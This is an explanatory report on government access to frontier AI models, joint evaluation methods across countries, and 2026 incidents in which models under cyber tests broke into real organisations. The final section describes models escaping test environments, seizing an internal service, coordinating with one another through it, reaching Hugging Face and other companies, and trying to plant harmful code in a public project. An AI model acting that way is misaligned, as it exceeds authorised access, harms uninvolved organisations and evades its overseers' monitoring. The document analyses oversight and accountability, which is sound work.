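After the controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to US organisations first and continued to discuss access for foreign partners with the US government. AISI was an exception and was using the model again in July, when agents being tested acted against real people and organisations.

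ENISA gained access to both models in September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Commission confirmed the tests about a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. ENISA had waited days for OpenAI's model and five months for Anthropic's, counting from the April announcement. It still didn't have Anthropic's newest version, Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. Neither side has disclosed which safeguards were switched off, so outsiders can't tell whether ENISA's results will be comparable with AISI's.

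AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release either. Comparable US organisations did, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government replied that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get either company's next models. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its early access. His statement followed what *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) describes as a White House hold.

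Anthropic has not explained its decision on Mythos 5.1. It had paused some outside cyber tests after AISI's July incident, and a developer might also hesitate to give its next model to an institute that had just published something embarrassing about the last one. For the models that Kelly wrote about, pressure from Washington is the more likely cause, because two rival companies held back at once. Such pressure explains the Mythos 5.1 decision less well, since OpenAI was giving AISI its new model around the same time.

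### Who can compel whom

**The United States.** An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary testing framework, which was ready by early August. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) stresses that the government does not compel developers to take part. Participating developers let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they give it to any other trusted partner. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

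The framework covers models whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold. The director of the US National Security Agency helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider would catch a mistake, and that the government has published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The paper proposes that publicly funded research centres, such as one run by the non-profit MITRE, check the threshold, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria.

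The framework is voluntary in law, so an American developer can decline, but refusing would be risky. Developers know that the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two best models off the market with a letter. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing capacity for the testers' research. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

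The European Commission's AI Office has formal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. It can request access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

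How far this reaches depends on what counts as being on the EU market, a point Caroli made about Mythos in April. The Commission's guidelines count internal use of a model if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there. The Commission may also have a simpler argument for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. Anthropic sells Fable 5 in Europe, so an evaluation of it could reasonably extend to what the model does without its filters, though Anthropic might dispute that.

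The AI Act gives these powers to the Commission, not to ENISA, which got access to Mythos 5 through an agreement. The Commission hasn't said whether Anthropic agreed because the August deadline was approaching. If so, the Act helped ENISA get access before anyone had formally used it.

Staffing is a tighter limit. According to The Next Web, the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36 to cover all the general-purpose models that fall under the Act. A team that size could request a model quickly but take a long time to learn much from it.

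Britain's AISI has no statutory power over developers. Answering for the government in *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025) told Parliament that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use. In June 2026, a peer pointed out that AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. (Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.) The peer wanted AISI to be able to delay a launch, but the minister did not take up the idea and held to the government's position.

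AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and has earned a lot of it by being useful. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Outsiders cannot easily check AISI's arrangements, because ministers do not give a "running commentary" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) on which models it tests.

An agreement between governments has not removed this dependence. In April 2024 the British and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They still work together and published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. But the agreement did not get Britain an exemption in June.

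| Body | What it can require | What it can only ask for |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | That a US developer stop foreign access, unless the courts rule otherwise | Early access for its own testers |
| NSA, under the testing framework | Nothing | Up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Documents, and access for evaluation, from providers on the EU market | Access to models that are not on the EU market |
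| ENISA | Nothing under the AI Act | Any model |
| AISI | Nothing | Any closed model |

These powers could conflict. Suppose the Commerce Department forbade all foreign access to an Anthropic model in September, and the Commission ordered Anthropic to provide that model in October. Anthropic could not obey both. It could apply for a US licence, contest any fine from the Commission on the ground that compliance was illegal in the US, or withdraw the model from Europe. The problem didn't arise in June because the Commission's powers would not take effect for another seven weeks.

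### Should developers choose their own testers?

Someone has to decide who gets a reduced-safeguard model, and so far it has mostly been the developer. The case for leaving it that way goes roughly as follows:

1. A powerful model with few safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. Every additional tester makes a leak or an accident more likely.
3. The developer is the best judge of who can handle the model securely.
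4. The developer can decide faster than a government could.
5. Therefore the developer should choose the testers.

The danger from a model of this class is real, given what Mythos Preview did on the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, but restricting it helps only until other models catch up. In July 2026 the institute found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Restricting a new model therefore gives defenders some months to repair their systems, perhaps more in the case of Mythos, and ENISA spent five of those months waiting.

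Every extra tester adds some risk, even an experienced one, as AISI's accident showed. But by June, Anthropic was prepared to let about 200 organisations use Mythos. Compared with that, the extra risk from one EU agency on agreed security terms looks small, and the agency's findings could inform 27 governments.

The developer's judgement is the least convincing part of the case. Anthropic knows its model better than anyone, but vetting a partner requires knowing who owns it, who works there and which foreign intelligence services are interested in it, and governments usually know more about that. Semafor reports that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If the officials were right, Anthropic misjudged a partner it had chosen itself.

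Developers can give governments access quickly. AISI had Mythos Preview at once, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week. But ENISA waited five months for Mythos, so the speed of access depended mostly on the developer's willingness and the US government's intervention. Negotiating secure handling also took time, which is a fair reason for some of the delay. A government that had settled those terms before the next launch wouldn't need to negotiate them again.

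Critics also object that defence becomes unequal, because the first companies to get Mythos were American and could repair their systems before anyone else knew what to look for. Anthropic's supporters can reply that much of the benefit spreads, since a hospital in Lisbon also gets the patch when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000 flaws found in Glasswing's first month. The supporters' reply is a good one for widely used software, but not for a system that only the Portuguese health service runs. Governments also can't learn from a patch how dangerous the next model will be. Chatham House argues that if foreign institutes can't test the models, governments will have less shared knowledge to work from in a crisis that affects them all.

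Another objection is that a developer may be tempted to give places in Glasswing, which are valuable, to good customers or to governments it would like as customers. OpenAI's offer to the Commission came while its main competitor was refusing to attend a hearing, which probably helped OpenAI's standing in Brussels. That doesn't make the offer bad, and competition got the Commission a model sooner. The more serious worry is that developers will prefer lenient testers. RUSI observes that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access precisely because it is a regulator. If so, a body that can punish a developer will get less access than one that can't, unless it uses its powers. However, AISI has published unflattering findings about several developers and has mostly kept its access, with the main exception in autumn 2026.

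A tester that depends on invitations also can't plan, and may soften its criticism to get the next one. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 decision that such an institute "has no teeth", and called for compulsory independent testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute went further, arguing that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. This seems too pessimistic, given that AISI's early access resumed within weeks. But the June controls support his underlying point. Anthropic wanted to give ENISA a model and could not, so even a developer's firm promise of access holds only if its government allows it.

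The premises support keeping the group of testers small and vetting them for security, but not leaving the choice entirely to the developer. Someone other than the developer could publish the security requirements, and any national AI institute that met them could then expect a place. RUSI similarly asks for published criteria for each level of access and some recourse for those who are refused. The Commission is working with ENISA on a European blueprint for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. This should at least remove secure handling as a reason for delay.

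None of this would bind the US government. A paper from the University of Surrey therefore recommends that countries negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls before anyone loses access. The US could use the exemption list in the letter of 26 June for this purpose. Lutnick exempted the organisations in Annex A by name, and he could have added AISI and ENISA. Adding them would guarantee their access only if he or his successor also gave up the right to remove them without notice.

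## Running the same test in several countries

When only a few institutes can get access to a new model, other governments must decide how much to rely on those institutes' results. They can repeat the test, compare the result with one of their own, or recognise the result, which means acting on it as if their own staff had produced it.

To repeat a test, an institute needs the same model version, questions, settings and software as the original run. Two institutes can compare results from different settings if they score answers the same way and know enough about each other's methods to tell whether a difference comes from the model or the testing. To recognize each other's results, governments need an agreement on whose tests count and a way to withdraw recognition if a laboratory proves unreliable. Governments have such agreements for some products. One between the EU and the United States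 has covered tests of telecommunications equipment since 1998, but nothing similar exists for AI models.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between a second team getting statistically similar numbers and a second team reaching a similar conclusion with a different set-up. Governments mostly need the second kind of repetition. A gap between one institute's score of 62 per cent and another's 58 matters less than whether both conclude that the model can break into a small company's network.

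Similar scores can be hard to get even when the same test is repeated. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a rerun of three models on fourteen public tests that compared each individual score with the published record. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92 per cent of the scores matched, and random variation in the models' answers could explain the rest. On another test, the two runs had no questions in common. The study traces mismatches to data-processing software that had changed the order of the rows.

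### What the international network can decide

The main forum for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator.

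The members can test models together, agree on methods and publish guidance. The network can't order a member to run a test or accept another member's result, and it can't require a developer to provide a model.

Agreement on methods is tentative. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus from the San Diego meeting, including that evaluators should state in advance what they are testing for and publish enough for others to repeat the work. NIST (2026), the parent body of the American institute CAISI, called the same consensus "preliminary" and added that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

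### The three joint exercises

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced each member's role in the network's joint tests. They found three published exercises, the last from July 2025.

The pilot of autumn 2024 is now history, since its model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, is long out of date. It is still the clearest case of institutes getting different scores and finding out why. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the model the same two public tests:

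| Institute | School maths, per cent correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

To explain the gap in maths, the three teams shared their code and read each other's transcripts. They found that their programs extracted the model's final answer in different ways and cut off its reasoning at different lengths. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the teams fixed these differences.

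The reading gap arose because the American team deliberately told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. All three scores were correct, and the American one shows what the model could do with help. The US institute also tested the model in fourteen languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

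The second exercise, in early 2025, focused mainly on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would help with harms such as violent crime or invasions of privacy. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin parts on slightly different computing set-ups. People fluent in each language judged the answers. On average, one model responded acceptably 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent.

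A third AI model graded the same answers. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. In a typical disagreement, the AI grader passed an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Two countries relying on such a grader could therefore report different levels of safety when only the grader's skill in their languages differed. Britain led a separate cybersecurity part, which included over 130,000 prompts and 40 longer hacking tasks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

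The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that the models' actions had no real-world effects. The larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller in about 23 per cent. AI graders disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

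A good score in this part could also reflect a lack of skill. Both models did better in Farsi than in English when an attacker had hidden malicious instructions in a harmless task. The Canadian team suspects that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe in that language as they improve.

For the cybersecurity part, which Britain led, AISI, the EU's AI Office and the Australian institute ran two open models on 119 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. The choice of task set made by far the biggest difference. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens gained almost nothing, though this is a poor guide to current models, which AISI has since allowed up to 100 million on its ranges. More randomness in the output hurt one model but not the other. (The report's closing summary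 swaps the two models' names on this point.)

Faulty test environments were a bigger worry. A keyword search found signs of a fault in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable model would probably have worked around many of these faults, so the results may understate what these two models could do.

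The countries shared the work unevenly. According to Adan and colleagues, Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three exercises, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs of their own. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The published reports may omit some of the smaller contributors' work, but no public evidence shows that Kenya could have repeated the test of its own tasks.

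### Shared software

Members mostly run tests with two open-source programs, Inspect and Moonshot. AISI maintains Inspect. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that Singapore's government set up, maintains Moonshot. Singapore used Moonshot for its parts of the joint exercises, and the cybersecurity part of the third exercise ran on Inspect. The cybersecurity part also used CAISI's version of one set of hacking tasks, although the United States did not join the exercise.

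Using the same program removes many accidental differences, but it also gives everyone the same bugs. In the pilot, Singapore's low maths score stood out because the other institutes had got different scores. If all three had used the same faulty set-up, they would have agreed on a score about six points too low. The network therefore benefits from having two programs, even though one would be more convenient.

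### Why two institutes get different scores

Take an invented case in which institutes X and Y test one model on the same 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. X reports 248 successes in 400 attempts, or 62 per cent, and Y reports 200, or 50 per cent. To see whether chance could explain the 12-point gap, they calculate its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary if they repeated both runs:

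standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

= √[(0.62 × 0.38)/400 + (0.50 × 0.50)/400] = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

Here *p* is each institute's success rate and *n* is its number of attempts. If the two set-ups were equally good, the gap would be within 1.96 standard errors, or 6.8 points, about 95 per cent of the time. A gap of 12 points probably has a cause other than chance.

Y now adopts X's settings one after another, making 400 new attempts each time.

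| Run | Successes | Rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y's original settings | 200 | 50% | |
| Y with X's time limit | 208 | 52% | +2 |
| Y with X's time limit and tools | 240 | 60% | +8 |
| Y with X's time limit, tools and prompt | 244 | 61% | +1 |
| X's own run | 248 | 62% | +1 |

Each change has a margin of error of just under 7 points, so only the effect of the tools can be distinguished from chance. The time limit and the prompt may have had small effects or none. To detect a 2-point effect, Y would need at least 4,800 attempts per setting, twelve times as many as it made.

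The order of the changes can also matter. If the new tools help only when the model has enough time to use them, Y would have seen a smaller effect from the tools if it had changed them first. Running all eight combinations of the three settings would show whether this happens.

The calculation also applies only to these 40 tasks. If X and Y want to draw conclusions about hacking in general, they learn less from ten attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of ten tasks. In the extreme case, the model solves each task either every time or never, so Y has 40 useful observations instead of 400. The standard error of its 50 per cent success rate then rises from 2.5 to 7.9 points.

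The pilot's maths test has 1,319 questions, so by the same formula the initial 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the United States was more than six standard errors. Chance could not plausibly explain it. After the correction, Britain still scored 1.6 points below the United States. That gap is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance or a small remaining difference in method.

### The guidance of July 2026

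The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses, and it builds on a NIST draft whose use is voluntary.

Its rule on comparability is that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. To find out what a model can do at its best, they may need to adapt the prompt to that model. OpenAI similarly argues that a standard set-up suits comparisons between systems but can understate what they can do. X and Y should therefore score answers in the same way, and then decide whether to test the model with a fixed set of tools or with the best ones.

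Much of the remaining advice would make a result easier for another country to check:

- Evaluators should tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 per cent of the questions are for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test.
- They should keep complete logs, including the model's version, the company that served it, every setting, and whether its safeguards were on.
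- They should compare an AI grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.
- They should read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as looking up the answers online, and report it when a model mentions that it is being tested.

The guidance covers only existing tests that software can grade. It leaves out agents and attacks on safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for how to configure a sandbox. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow all of it and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. It gives only partial help with the long attacks that AISI runs on its ranges. The network has not settled what evaluators with little money should do first, or how to tell when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions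 in AI measurement* (2026), members will work on agents next.

### The agreement between Britain and Canada

Two members have since gone a little further. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from 2024 between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) uses firm language for some parts and looser language for others:

| Subject | Wording | Status |
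|---|---|---|
| Regular exchanges on model capabilities, risks and testing methods | "establishing" | Commitment |
| Better information-sharing, including through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance | "will enhance" | Commitment |
| Work on compatible security standards | "will take action" | Commitment to work together, with the content still open |
| Staff exchanges | "exploring" | Intention |
| Coordinated evaluations | "exploring" | Intention |

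The commitments include no dates, budgets or staff numbers. The standards are supposed to "enable recognition" of good security practices, which is different from recognising each other's test results. If the coordinated evaluations happen, they could give Canada its first recorded model runs in a joint test, but Canada and Britain could still reject each other's findings.

### Could one country's test replace another's?

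The best argument for relying on a foreign test is that it saves computing and, more importantly, the time of skilled staff. In the third exercise, the basic run of the hacking tasks could use at most about 3 billion tokens per model (119 tasks × 10 attempts × 2.5 million), which would cost around $6,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens. People who can design tasks, find faults in the test environment and interpret transcripts are much scarcer than computing, and it would be wasteful for ten institutes to have their staff all do the same work.

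A country can't always rely on results from tests run in another language. In the tests of fraud and leaks, the smaller model behaved safely in 35 per cent of French tasks but only about 24 per cent of English ones, while the larger model did better in English. France therefore can't estimate a model's French score by subtracting a standard amount from its English one. In the second exercise, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 points, so Kenya couldn't have learned much about one model by testing the other.

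A country's law can change what counts as a safe answer. Vij and colleagues include a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian copyright in Eliot's work expired at the start of 2016, fifty years after the year he died, but British copyright lasts until the end of 2035. Refusing to reproduce the poem therefore respects British law but is needlessly unhelpful in Canada. Regulators also have their own duties. The European Commission could use a British test as evidence, but the AI Act doesn't require it to accept the result.

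Trust is the hardest condition to meet, because outsiders often can't check the result. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses Claude Mythos Preview as an example. AISI and another British group had evaluated the model independently, but other researchers couldn't reproduce the safety claims, partly because Anthropic had redacted key sections of its risk report and relied heavily on internal methods. Some secrecy is justified. The Canadian institute favours openness in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), but accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons or hacking. Foreign governments can therefore check the least about the tests that matter most for security. An enclave could prove which model and questions produced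 a score, but it couldn't prove that the questions were good.

A country can reasonably rely on another's test when both care about the same version of the model and the tasks depend little on language or local law, such as attacking a simulated network. Tests of how well safeguards work in Kiswahili or under Canadian copyright law need local judges, but they could work from a run made abroad, as most members did in the second exercise.

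In either case, the borrowing institute should ask for the full logs, through a confidential channel if necessary, and read a sample of them. In the pilot, someone who read 132 of Singapore's 1,319 maths transcripts could have expected to find about eight answers that the software had misread or cut short.

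## When tests reached real organisations: who had which duty

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered, also by reading old transcripts, that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI, Meta, Google and AISI disclosed similar cases between July and September. In all of them, models under test acted on systems that nobody had authorised them to access.

The tests took place on a private vendor's ranges, on a government institute's range and at a developer's own facility. Every test needs someone to set the task, configure the network, watch the runs, stop them if necessary, notice when something has gone wrong and tell the people affected. The 2026 cases show what happens when neither of two organisations, or neither of two teams in the same one, takes on one of these duties.

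### Irregular's ranges and four developers

Anthropic started looking because of someone else's accident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began a review of its own cyber tests on 23 July, stopped all of them the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next. It went through 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and four of those six had hit the same organisation. (Anthropic later counted seven runs in four incidents.)

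All six runs used environments from Irregular, the testing vendor. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and Anthropic says that neither company knew. The earliest incident dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It had reached two of them by the time it published its account on 30 July. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data.

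Irregular then told its other customers. On 29 July it told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a test, and OpenAI made this public on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026). Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's service. According to Reuters, the news site The Information had reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also altered the company's internal systems.

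Google was last, confirming on 18 September that its Gemini model had reached the protected systems of three companies in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, the model did no damage and stopped once it had identified the companies as real.

### One faulty scenario or three?

Anthropic and Irregular describe the cause differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single scenario, in which the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company, and their usual background check missed a little-known real domain that matched it. The instructions included the target's addresses inside the simulated network, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed there,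 but in a handful they targeted the real domain.

Anthropic reports that each of its three incidents came from a different fictional scenario, and mentions a matching name in only one.

The two accounts fit together if Irregular made two separate mistakes. The matching name affected one scenario, which several developers used, while the open connection affected at least three scenarios. Irregular's account explains OpenAI's case and Anthropic's worst one, and Irregular says it is concentrating on that incident. The account doesn't explain Anthropic's other two cases, in which the models reached organisations unrelated to the fictional company. Google's case also suggests that the connection mattered more than the name, since one made-up name is unlikely to have matched three companies.

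The difference affects what Irregular had to fix. If a single scenario was to blame, Irregular only had to switch it off, but if the connection was open in several, someone had to check every environment with the same set-up. Anthropic's count is therefore the better guide to what needed fixing. Irregular partly concedes this when it says that most of the issues it found stemmed from controls on internet access.

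### AISI's own range

AISI's own staff built the range, set the task and ran the machines, so there was no vendor to misunderstand. They had left the internet connection open on purpose.

The test began on 25 July and compared an existing range with a new one. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It wanted the models to be able to download tools, as a real attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

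On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, the institute had ended every run and isolated the machines. Before publishing its report on 4 August, the institute told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had approached. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery, that one of its models was involved.

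According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks that the models could attack and named several systems that were off limits. It didn't specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because models went out of bounds in other runs where they had everything they needed.

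AISI also accepts that, more generally, it didn't reassess the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models in mind.

Running its own range helped AISI, though less than it could have. The institute took three days to notice a problem that went undetected for about three months at Irregular. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, and AISI caught the problem only because its general security monitoring happened to pick up the traffic.

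### OpenAI's own facility

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, operator and tester, yet the relevant knowledge was still scattered. Its technical report on the incident describes several warnings that came before the models reached Hugging Face.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw a model use the internet when it wasn't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which the models were using an internal software service to pass messages to one another and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

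The service went down late on 4 July under the load. OpenAI investigated the next day and found that the models had taken administrator-level control of it. Engineers took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the models had found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

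The advice on 27 June is easier to defend than the restart. The June alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, and an evaluation of hacking skills naturally produces suspicious activity. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that the models had seized control of a shared service, but it treated this mainly as a set of software flaws to repair. The June responders had already seen the message-passing, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about it or how significant it was. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

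The OpenAI case shows that the person who sets the tasks also has a safety duty. The test contained 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's own evaluations no model had ever solved 198 of them (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another. OpenAI considers such tasks a significant reason why the models began probing their surroundings.

### The dates

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester found out | When it told those affected | When it went public |
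|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at Irregular | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | May | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta, at Irregular | May | Late July | No date given | 5 August |
| Google, at Irregular | May | End of July | No date given | 18 September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
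| OpenAI, at its own facility | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |

The May dates for OpenAI and Meta come from *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which dates all of the Irregular cases to that month, but at least one of Anthropic's cases was earlier.

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible only after another internal alert on 19 July.

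Hugging Face's announcement also helped uncover the other cases. It helped OpenAI identify its own part in the intrusion, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular told the other developers. Irregular called OpenAI only 13 days after Hugging Face's announcement. Before then, some of the break-ins had gone unnoticed for months.

This is a good argument against Google's position. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google didn't think the case required public disclosure. Google had made sure the three companies knew, and may have felt this was enough. But public reports also warn developers and vendors who have the same fault and don't know it. Irregular had already told its affected customers by the end of July, so Google's silence probably did little harm here.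 If OpenAI and Anthropic had taken the same view a few weeks earlier, the connection at Irregular might have stayed open.

On 7 August, a spokesperson for Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular had already told Google by then. It later explained that it had waited for its customers to comment first, out of respect for their own processes. A vendor has good commercial reasons to keep its customers' secrets, but keeping them here meant that the public learned of the fourth developer seven weeks after the first.

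### Who did what

| Duty | Anthropic, at Irregular | Meta, at Irregular | AISI | OpenAI, at its own facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the task | Irregular wrote the scenarios; Anthropic's prompt denied that there was internet access | Irregular wrote the scenario | AISI | OpenAI, using an outside benchmark |
| Configured the network | Irregular, after a misunderstanding with Anthropic | Irregular | AISI | OpenAI |
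| Watched the runs | Nobody live, as far as is known | Unclear | AISI, through general security monitoring | OpenAI, through general security monitoring |
| Could stop the runs | Both companies | Irregular, and presumably Meta | AISI | OpenAI |
| Detected the problem | Anthropic | Irregular, after Anthropic's warning | AISI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Told those affected | Anthropic | Irregular says it made sure that they knew | AISI, with GitHub | OpenAI, though Hugging Face already knew of the break-in |

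Every test had someone who could stop it, but monitoring was the weak point. Katie Moussouris, whose firm helps companies manage software flaws, said she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to notice and by the lack of real-time monitoring (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Anthropic later confirmed much of this criticism. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests had ended.

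OpenAI's case differs because its monitoring worked on 27 June and people responded. They had to decide whether what they saw was serious enough to interrupt a test, apparently without a rule for when to stop.

The table has few certain entries for Meta. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, asked the company many of the same questions in a letter of 7 August: whether its staff had watched the tests live, when it detected the activity, when it notified the organisation, and who at Meta may approve a test with reduced safeguards. She asked for answers by 7 September. Meta had promised a full account once it had all the facts.

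### How often did it happen?

The published figures give these rates:

Anthropic: 6 ÷ 141,006 = 0.0043 per cent, or about 1 run in 23,500

AISI: 10 ÷ 122 = 8.2 per cent, or about 1 run in 12

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but the two organisations counted different things, so its range was not necessarily 1,900 times as dangerous.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any run in which a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, including failed attempts. AISI's count would probably have been lower by Anthropic's standard.

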